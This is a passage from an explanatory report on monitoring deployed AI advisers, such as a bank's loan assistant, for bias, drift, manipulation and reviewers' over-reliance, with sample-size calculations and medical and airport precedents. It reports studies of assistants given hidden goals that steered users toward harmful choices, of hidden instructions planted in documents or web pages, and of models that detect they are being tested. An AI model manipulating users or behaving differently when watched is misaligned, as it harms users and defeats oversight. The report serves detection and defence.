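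A similar task about health supplements gave different results. There, 55% switched with manipulative tactics, 41% with only the hidden goal and 46% with the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging, and that the health cards were more convincing because they imitated customer reviews. Neither fund was objectively wrong, so the financial result measures influence, not harm. Part of the effect may come from having a conversation instead of reading cards.

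In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant or to one of two assistants with hidden incentives. The choices concerned purchases and emotional problems, and each had one clearly best option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The rate with the neutral assistant was much lower, though the paper reports it as 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. The choices were hypothetical, so people might have been more careful with their own money.

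Sabour and colleagues tested two manipulative assistants with a hidden goal. The one that also had established psychological tactics didn't cause more harmful choices than the other. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between their two chat groups in how often people switched funds. A bank that checks its assistant's explanations only for pressure or appeals to fear could therefore miss a supplier's influence, because the instruction to favor a product may be in a prompt the bank never sees.

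## Monitoring a system in use

A bank can audit its loan assistant before launch, correct the bias it finds and teach its officers to check the advice. A year later, the audit may no longer apply to the system in use. The supplier may have replaced the model twice, applicants may have learned what improves their chances, and officers who once read every file may be approving most of them in seconds.

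Tests leave out a lot about how an AI system will behave in use, even on the day it launches. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They note that most tests take place in controlled settings and that a model can give different answers to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

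### What changes after launch

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a model's cases can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome doesn't, as when the bank starts lending in a farming region. In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, as when a recession causes more defaults but the files of people who default look much the same as before. In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. If energy prices double, a bakery with the same accounts as last year's successful borrowers may be much more likely to fail. Concept drift is especially hard for a lender to notice, because the applications still look normal and the change only shows up when borrowers default.

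A model's output can also affect the cases it is later given. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this a feedback loop and notes that it can perpetuate unfairness even if the model met a fairness standard at launch. If the assistant refuses loans to too many women, fewer women build up a repayment record, and their next applications are weaker.

Clinicians may also become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. Individual reviewers also see too few cases to judge a model's overall performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found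 that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising this, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

### Replaying cases to find bias

To monitor bias, the bank should log the exact text the model received for each application, the versions of the model and prompt, the recommendation, the officer's decision and eventually the outcome. It can then compare approval rates for male and female applicants, or rerun logged cases with one attribute changed.

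Comparing approval rates takes a lot of applicants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The approval rates are p₁ and p₂, and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used to plan paired audits. If the bank approves 50% of men and 45% of women, it needs about 1,560 applications from each group. With 300 applications a month, half of them from women, collecting that many would take more than ten months, and the supplier might change the model several times before then.

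A replay is a paired audit of logged applications. It needs far fewer cases, because differences between applicants don't add noise:

pairs = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the gap and d is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. Some of those differences come from randomness in the model, so an unstable model needs a larger test.

| Method of detecting a 5-point gap | Share of pairs with different answers | Cases needed |
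|---|---|---|
| Compare real men and women | – | 1,560 of each |
| Replay, unstable model | 25% | about 780 pairs |
| Replay, fairly stable model | 10% | about 310 pairs |
| Replay, all changes in one direction | 5% | about 150 pairs |

The bank can run 310 pairs in an afternoon, so it can repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. It should use one fixed set of cases each time so that it can compare versions. It should also add a sample of recent cases, because the mix of applicants changes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on auditing medical AI, warns that retesting after every change is hardest where suppliers update often. A bank that can't get advance notice of updates could run the fixed set every week.

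To prepare a pair of files that differ in the applicant's gender, the bank has to change her name, every pronoun and the reference from her former employer, since one leftover "she" would make the file inconsistent. If the assistant searches the web, the bank also has to save the search results and use the same ones with both versions.

A replay tests only the model. If it finds no gap but the bank still approves fewer women, the cause may be the officers, a proxy the replay didn't change or a real difference in finances. The bank still needs to track approval rates. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends recalculating them regularly with recent data to detect "fairness drift", in which a once fair model becomes biased as conditions change. The bank should also break the rates down by loan type and branch, because overall rates can hide gaps. Pymetrics' hiring tool, for example, passed the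 four-fifths rule overall but failed it in many individual positions.

A statistically significant gap shouldn't be the only trigger for action, because a very large test can detect a trivial one. With 100,000 replayed pairs, 10% of which get different answers, the bank could reliably detect a gap of 0.3 percentage points. Dolin and colleagues handle declining performance by setting a tolerance in advance and testing whether the decline exceeds it. The bank would struggle to defend any tolerance for gender bias, but it could use one to decide how urgently to act. For example, it might return to the previous version the same day if the gap exceeds 2 points, and investigate within a month if the gap is smaller.

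Someone also needs the authority to act on what monitoring finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care. Its monitoring plans specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act when it changes and what they should do. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model and a fixed order of responses: pause the model, recalibrate it and, if necessary, retire it. At the bank, the steward should also reopen applications that the biased version refused, because correcting the model does not help people it has already harmed.

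### When the bank doesn't know who belongs to which group

Many deployers lack the demographic data they need to compare approval rates. For example, Pymetrics had no recorded race for about 60% of its applicants. Replays avoid much of this problem because the auditor sets the attribute and doesn't need to know the applicant's real race or religion. But replays can't replace a comparison of the final decisions.

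The bank could ask applicants to volunteer the information, though those who decline may differ from those who answer. It could also guess from names and addresses, but wrong guesses usually shrink the apparent gap. Suppose the bank has two groups of equal size and guesses wrongly for a random 20% of each. A true gap of 5 points would then appear as 3 points:

apparent gap = (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 5 = 3

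Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 5 would raise the number of applicants needed in each group from 1,560 to about 4,300. In practice, mistakes in guessing applicants' groups from their names aren't random. A model that penalises certain names will mostly harm people whose group is easy to guess from their name, so relying on these guesses could make the gap look larger than it is.

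Collecting the data creates a privacy risk for applicants, who have to trust the bank with their ethnicity or religion as well as their finances. Removing names from the logs offers limited protection, because timestamps and details of activity can still identify people, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. The bank can reduce the risk by storing demographic data separately from loan files, letting only its auditors link the two, and publishing only totals for reasonably large groups. Some risk remains, which is a good reason to use replays wherever they are sufficient.

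### Checking whether reviewers still review

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person appears to control a system but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do so. It recommends explicitly testing whether reviewers have the power to challenge the system. Some of these tests can use the logs.

The simplest measure to monitor is the override rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software built by generative models, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing it. If a loan assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 100 randomly chosen files contain no errors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An officer who accepts all 100 recommendations has therefore almost certainly accepted a wrong one. In a week with only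 20 files, the chance of no errors is 36%, so a week without an override is weak evidence that the officer isn't reviewing the files.

An officer can also have a normal override rate and still miss most of the model's errors, as Officer A did. Once the bank knows from outcomes or a second review which advice was right, it should calculate override rates separately for right and wrong advice. To measure the model's influence, the bank also needs the officer to record her own judgement on a random sample of files before she sees the recommendation.

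These independent judgements can also show whether the officer and the model tend to be wrong on the same files. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes testing this for clinicians, and gives the example of breast cancer screening, where the lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. If the officer and the model are each wrong on 10% of files and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1%. If half of the model's errors are on files the officer also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%, and her review offers much less protection than her accuracy suggests.

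The time a loan officer spends reviewing a file is easy to log but hard to interpret. Forty seconds on a file with a business plan and three years of accounts is a reason to investigate, but an experienced officer may need only two minutes for a simple renewal. If the bank sets a minimum time, officers can leave a file open while they do something else. A fall in the whole team's median review time is therefore better evidence of less careful review than one fast decision, especially if officers have also stopped opening the supporting documents.

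The bank must then decide what happens when an officer and the model disagree. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists the handling of divergent assessments among its questions for organisations that use such tools. If officers must write a page to justify an override but can accept the model's output with one click, a low override rate may reflect their wish to avoid paperwork more than their trust in the model.

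### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case lets the bank test reviewers without waiting years for repayments. The bank puts a file with a known error among the real ones and records whether the officer catches it. If she catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13

Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 seeded errors.

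Airports have used this method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that randomly added images of guns and other threats to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Airports now commonly do this with 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the image.

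Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, covering 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. A screener whose catch rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Seeded cases therefore measured a real skill, although screeners caught projected images more often than real items. A bank should likewise expect its officers to miss real errors more often than seeded ones.

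The researchers also calculated how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from bad ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Averaged over the four years, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 tests per person. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when the number of tests is multiplied by k:

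new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

For 50 tests, k is 50/125, or 0.4, which gives a reliability of 0.48. If loan officers differed as much as these screeners did, about half of the variation in their scores after 50 seeded files would be due to luck.

The airport's tests became less informative as screeners improved. The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because higher average catch rates left less room for differences between screeners. Screeners may have improved partly because they recognised images they had seen before. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the method. A bank using this method would need to keep writing new errors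 that look like the assistant's real ones.

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so seeding threats may keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance. It can also show when performance declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after only ten minutes.

A loan officer sees far fewer cases than an airport screener. If errors were seeded at this airport's rate of 2.9%, an officer who handles eight files a day would need about ten months to see 50 of them. A team of ten would see that many in about a month, enough to roughly estimate the team's catch rate but not each officer's.

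The bank should also include test files on which the model's advice is known to be right. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would have scored perfectly. Test files work best for errors that an officer can find in a single file, such as a misread tax return. They work poorly for a $5,000 gender bias, which she can't see without comparing many applicants.

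### Seeding errors in medicine

Medicine offers less precedent for tests during real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found only four real-world studies of whether vigilance declines over time. Two mixed simulated items into live work, but they involved radar and airport baggage. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians received deliberately wrong advice, but on written cases.

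*Reinforcing human centrality in AI through Prediction Poisoning* (Quintarelli, 2019), a post on a personal blog, proposes occasionally giving doctors wrong predictions to keep them attentive. A third opinion would settle any disagreement between the doctor and the machine. The danger is that a doctor might act on a planted error before anyone corrects it. A hospital could avoid this by using invented patients or old scans with known diagnoses and blocking any orders that result. A bank using this method would need a similar block to stop a test file from producing a real loan or refusal.

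### Tracing manipulation

Guidance on monitoring for manipulation is less developed. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor manipulative design and sycophancy, and Rao and colleagues list this among the gaps in knowledge. A bank can still build useful checks from what it knows about how these attacks work.

Monitoring should start with a record of where each claim in a file came from, who supplied it, when, and whether anyone verified it. The record should include a copy of each web page the assistant reads, because an attacker can delete a planted complaint afterward. For each uploaded document, it should include both the text the model received and an image of the page as a person would see it. Text that appears only in the model's version may be a hidden instruction or list of skills.

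The bank can then run the assistant on each application with and without its unverified claims. Suppose the assistant recommends $30,000 for the full file and $18,000 without the employer's reference, the business plan's sales forecast and the search results, so that $12,000 of the recommendation depends on claims nobody has checked. The officer then knows which claims to check before approving the loan. The difference doesn't show that anyone lied, since honest applicants also make claims that take time to verify. The bank might require verification whenever unverified claims change the decision or move the sum by more than $5,000.

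Randomness can distort this comparison. If recommendations for the same file vary with a standard deviation of $4,000, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about $5,700. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces that to about $1,800. The bank should also remove all the unverified claims together before testing them one at a time, because if three websites repeat the same false complaint, deleting only one of them may not change the recommendation.

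Some attacks show up only when the bank compares many files. If the same unusual phrase suddenly appears in 6% of business plans, applicants may have discovered wording that makes the model more likely to recommend approval. Or they may have started using the same writing software, so the bank should test whether removing the phrase changes the recommendations. A jump in approvals for one broker's clients needs a similar investigation, starting with the documents those clients have in common.

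The bank can check whether explanations mislead officers by comparing the explanations with loan outcomes. If borrowers described as having "resilient cash flow" default as often as similar borrowers without that description, the phrase may be persuading officers without informing them. A faster test is to seed errors, which means deliberately inserting wrong recommendations, and measure how often officers accept them. Suppose officers accept 40% of wrong recommendations with the old explanation template and 60% with the supplier's new one. The bank would need about 94 seeded errors with each template for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also compare how often officers accept right recommendations, because a good explanation ought to increase acceptance of right recommendations more than acceptance of wrong ones.

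The investigator should be independent of the supplier, because the supplier may have written the misleading template. The investigator needs the power to block a web source, demand the full prompt, or show officers recommendations without explanations until the investigation ends.

### How many organisations monitor their models

Most of the available evidence on what deployers do comes from hospitals, and it doesn't support a simple claim that hardly anyone monitors AI. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, surveyed US hospitals about models that predict outcomes such as readmission. These are the figures for 2024 among hospitals that used such models:

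| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share that checked all or most models for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier. But hospitals reported these figures themselves, only 51% responded, and 18% of those using the models didn't know whether anyone evaluated them after launch. A hospital could also answer yes after a single evaluation. The published results cover only the models, so they don't show whether hospitals test how well clinicians catch errors.

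Other evidence suggests that monitoring is often basic. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring AI at all, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. A common approach was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after launch. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' figures, which describe hospitals rather than tools. Together, the findings suggest that monitoring is left mainly to hospitals.

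Some hospital systems have built formal programmes to monitor AI. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the university's health system chose its measures, starting with software that writes clinical notes. A panel rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9, and a measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility to be considered further. This sensibly avoids measuring only what is easy, but UCSF gives no results showing that the programme found or prevented harm. Keyes and colleagues' framework covers accuracy, technical failures and whether a system still benefits clinicians and patients.

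Bommasani and colleagues' hiring audit shows why good records matter and why they should be examined promptly. The data ended in December 2022, but they did not publish until 2026, too late to help most of the applicants concerned.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The strongest objection to these monitors is that they often depend on knowing which recommendations were right. Dolin and colleagues concede that the true outcomes are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. A bank can instead use early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months, or have senior officers review a random sample of cases without seeing the model's advice. But early signs can miss businesses that fail in their third year, and senior officers may share the model's biases.

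Another approach is to look for uncertainty instead of errors. Stanford HAI describes an "ensemble" method that estimates how uncertain each prediction from brain-bleed detection software is and warns the clinician at the time. Ensembles compare the output of several models on the same case, and disagreement between them is a reason for closer review. But if all the models were trained on similar data, they may give the same wrong answer.

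Waiting won't show the bank whether applicants it refused would have repaid, and approving some of them at random to find out is expensive. If about 70% would repay, the bank would need to make roughly 80 of these loans to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. If each loan were $5,000 and 24 borrowers repaid nothing, the bank would lose about $120,000 before counting any interest from the others. Separate estimates for men and women would double the cost. Even then, repayment of $5,000 is only a rough guide to whether someone could repay $40,000.

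If a medical model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, so a good prediction can look wrong. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) examines this kind of problem and argues that tracking average performance isn't necessarily the best approach. Some alternatives, including methods for monitoring fairness, need weaker assumptions about which patients receive which treatment, but their results can be harder to interpret. Replays and seeded cases avoid the problem of prevented outcomes because neither depends on what later happens to a real person. They can show that a model treats men and women differently, or that an officer missed a planted error, but not whether the model's forecasts have become less accurate.

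### False alarms, staff and cost

Frequent monitoring produces false alarms. A bank that makes six comparisons every month at the 5% threshold will average 3.6 false alarms a year if nothing is wrong. Staff who investigate several of these may start ignoring the rest, much as clinicians may with a sepsis model whose alerts are mostly false. Repeating any positive test on fresh cases would cut the average to 0.18 a year, or about one every five or six years. It would also lower the chance of detecting a real gap in any one month from 80% to 64%, though the chance of detecting it within two months would still be 87%.

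Monitoring reviewers by logging every document they open and testing them in secret could also easily become a way to discipline them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before test results have consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took an average of 214 tests per screener. A loan officer who reviews eight files a day would need about four years to complete that many at the airport's seeding rate. A few missed errors are therefore not a sound basis for punishing an officer, and the threat of punishment could push her to reject good advice to be safe. The bank should tell officers that seeded files exist, as the airport did with its screeners, and use the results mainly to find problems with workload, training or the screen.

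Cost is a more serious obstacle for small organisations. According to IHI, an American institute for healthcare improvement, most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, also reports significant gaps in validation and in measuring success. The interview study of radiologists suggests that small hospitals share resources through regional networks, and small lenders that use the same assistant could likewise share test cases.

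Some monitors take much more staff time than others. A replay of 310 pairs takes 620 runs of the model but little staff time once someone has prepared the cases. Fifty seeded files at half an hour each take 25 hours of officers' time, plus the work of writing realistic errors. A small lender should therefore start with replays at every model change, but it will still need some seeded files, because a replay can't show whether its officers have stopped reading the files.

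## Reducing bias and misplaced reliance

When monitoring shows that a loan assistant recommends smaller loans for women, or that officers accept its mistakes, the bank has to change the model, the file the model reads, the officer's task or the rules she works under. Correcting one fault can cause another. For example, a warning can make officers reject good advice along with bad.

### Hiding, forbidding or erasing an attribute

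Removing an applicant's race or gender from a file prevents a model from using it only if nothing else in the file reveals it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory), all with broadly similar academic standing. Models still showed racial bias. The colleges differ in more than race, but a correction aimed only at race significantly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

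The baker's file could likewise omit her gender but mention that she chaired a women's business network for three years. Deleting that line would remove a clue to her gender, but also evidence that she can run an organization.

A bank can instead tell the model to ignore the attribute. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple tests, the instructed models showed very little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black candidates and women. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, so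 the size of the gap is out of date. A bank still can't assume that an instruction that works in a short test will work in its full prompt.

Instructions can also change a model's language much more than its decisions. Redelmeier (2025) told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases (errors of reasoning, not prejudices against groups) in mind while it advised on 10 clinical cases. The answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

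The third option is to weaken the attribute inside the model, much as Mammen and colleagues weakened the "expertise" direction. Karvonen and Marks found a direction, u, in the same way, by comparing texts about two groups. They then found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model processes a real file, the method moves each activation, v, to the midpoint:

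v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If texts about men average 6 and texts about women average 2, every file's position is set to 4, and the rest of the activation is unchanged.

In the realistic hiring tests, this usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the bias from college names. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

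An earlier attempt was less robust. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reduced racial bias in simulated university admissions by 37% to 57% in one small model and 32% in another, but the correction could fail when the researchers changed the prompt's template or stated race explicitly. A bank would also need access to the model's internals, as it would to weaken the "expertise" direction. It can erase only the attributes it has thought of, so a preference for formal writing would remain if the bank hadn't considered it. In medicine, erasing a patient's sex could remove information needed for the diagnosis.

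### Checking claims before the model reads them

None of these methods helps against a false reference, so the bank has to verify claims itself, for example by getting account records directly from the applicant's other bank and phoning her former employer. It can then give the model one list of verified facts and another of the applicant's own statements.

Verification can make expert endorsements reliable enough for a model to defer to them. In the earlier calculation, 30% of endorsements are invented. Genuine endorsements are always right and invented ones are right half the time, so an endorsement has an 85% probability of being right. A model that is right 90% of the time on its own should not defer to it. If phone calls expose four fifths of the invented endorsements, 70 genuine and 6 invented ones remain out of every 100. The invented share falls to about 8%, and the probability that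 an endorsement is right rises to 96%, so deferring to it makes sense.

The side effect harms honest people whose claims are hard to check, such as a baker whose former employer has closed or is abroad. If the bank treats "unverified" as "false", it may create a new bias against immigrants. It would be better to let her prove her past employment another way, such as with old payslips.

The order in which people see information can also matter. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends that mental health experts in court cases use Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, a procedure in which they assess the evidence before they see context that might bias their assessment. The paper argues that experts need external procedures because being aware of their own biases isn't enough. A loan officer could similarly read the accounts first, then the business plan, and then the model's recommendation.

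### A first judgement before the advice

Having an officer reach her own view before she sees the model's figure gives her something to compare it with. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think instead of following a mental shortcut. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

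A 2021 experiment applied it to AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice with a simple explanation, while others had to do something before seeing it, such as wait.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
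|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the advice was right. The figures imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes lower reliance on correct predictions as a side effect. The designs that reduced over-reliance most also tended to frustrate people most.

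Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which it failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies, and *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found it made automation bias worse. In two experiments with 264 and 210 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of an explanation to make them work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

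The tasks in those two experiments, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, may explain why. A full explanation of a path lets people check it quickly, and people are more likely to check when checking takes little effort. For a loan officer, a link from each claim to the relevant page of the accounts may therefore help more than a compulsory wait.

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians did better when they saw an AI's analysis before or after making their own diagnosis. The study used 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant overall, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first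 scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This is weak evidence against judging first, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%. When advice is that good, a procedure that makes people follow it will look successful. Judging first still carried some risk, since scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after physicians consulted the AI.

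In the trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI, and its output then tended to match them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A bank should therefore record the officer's judgement where the model has no access to it.

### Confidence signals and timely warnings

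Qazi and colleagues, who had found that trained physicians follow ChatGPT's errors, tested a remedy in a randomised trial released in June 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. The control group saw only the recommendations.

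The other group also received a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. It had two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. Each recommendation also came with a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

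- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and even then a general safety warning stayed on the screen.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and produce a red light. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% would average 83% and produce an orange light, even though one model's rating was well below 80%.

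The planned session lasted about 75 minutes. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in graded the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, errors in the advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the nudge may recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different physicians and models.

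A bank should be careful about expecting the same benefit, because half of the advice in the trial was wrong. Suppose the nudge raised scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 4.8 points on cases with right advice, by making physicians doubt it. The average would be the observed gain of 7.6. But with an assistant that is wrong on only 10% of cases, the same nudge would lower the average score by 2.3 points:

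0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4.8 = −2.3

If it did no harm when the advice was correct, the gain at that error rate would be about 1.5 points. The overall average is consistent with either possibility.

The errors may also have been unusually easy for the lights to catch. The researchers inserted them deliberately, so the rating models would probably not have made them. A model's own mistakes are harder to catch, since similar models often share them, and one of the three raters was the same model that gave the advice. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show whether the lights would work alone.

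Warnings can also target manipulation. *AI Watchdog* tested a second program that monitors a user's conversation with an assistant and warns the user when it detects an attempt to steer them. Among the study's 150 participants, who were in five groups, those without a warning followed the assistant's steered recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those warned at the moment of the attempt. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly lower than without a warning. Teaching people about manipulation in advance also had no significant effect.

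The warning worked even though people rarely recognised the manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged it. But the study measured resistance to steered recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would also put people off good advice. The detector matched the script about 80% of the time. If it caught 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flagged 20% of honest ones, and 5% of messages were manipulative, only about one warning in six would be right, and officers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

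Changing the form of the advice may avoid some of these problems. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices were unbiased. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their choices stayed unbiased. A loan assistant could report that "sales fell by a third in March" instead of recommending a $20,000 loan. The loan officer would have to do more of the work herself, and she might benefit less from the model when its recommendation would have been right.

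### Telling reviewers about errors and prejudice

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, released in May 2026, tested whether showing people a model's limits helps them judge the model. A representative sample of 418 people in Britain rated an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Some first saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a great deal.

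The researchers compared people's ratings with how well the AI had performed. Examples alone made little difference. Disclosing the AI's limits affected ratings of individual predictions, but trust differed significantly from that of the group with the least information in only three of six analyses. The introduction accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well calibrated this trust was, compared with about 31% for the set of images a person saw. Ratings didn't become better calibrated with practice, perhaps because nobody told participants which predictions were right. The study measured trust, not decisions, so even a clear effect might not have changed what people did.

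The wording of a disclosure can change how much an AI's bias influences people. Vicente and Matute presented the same error rate as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, and the bias had less influence when they stressed the risk. Telling an officer that the AI is "wrong in 17 of 100 cases" may therefore protect against its bias better than saying it is "83% accurate". The nudge trial's panel showed accuracy, so showing the error rate instead might work better.

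Feedback identifies particular errors instead of describing errors in general, as disclosure does. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback made students much less willing to follow an unreliable adviser but more willing to accept the first mistake of a reliable adviser. A bank can give such feedback the same day by using seeded test cases.

Other training addresses the reviewer's own prejudices. Wilson and colleagues had participants take an implicit-association test either before or after screening résumés. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort words or pictures linked to racial groups and social status. Some employers use similar tests in unconscious-bias training. When participants took the test first, their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs was about 13% higher, and their preference for Asian candidates in low-paid jobs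 was lower by a similar amount. Wilson and colleagues count both differences as moves away from stereotypes that link White people with high status, but the lower preference for Asian candidates leaves those applicants worse off.

The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The 13% figure is also an average across all kinds of recommendation, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased AI in particular.

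### Who answers for the decision

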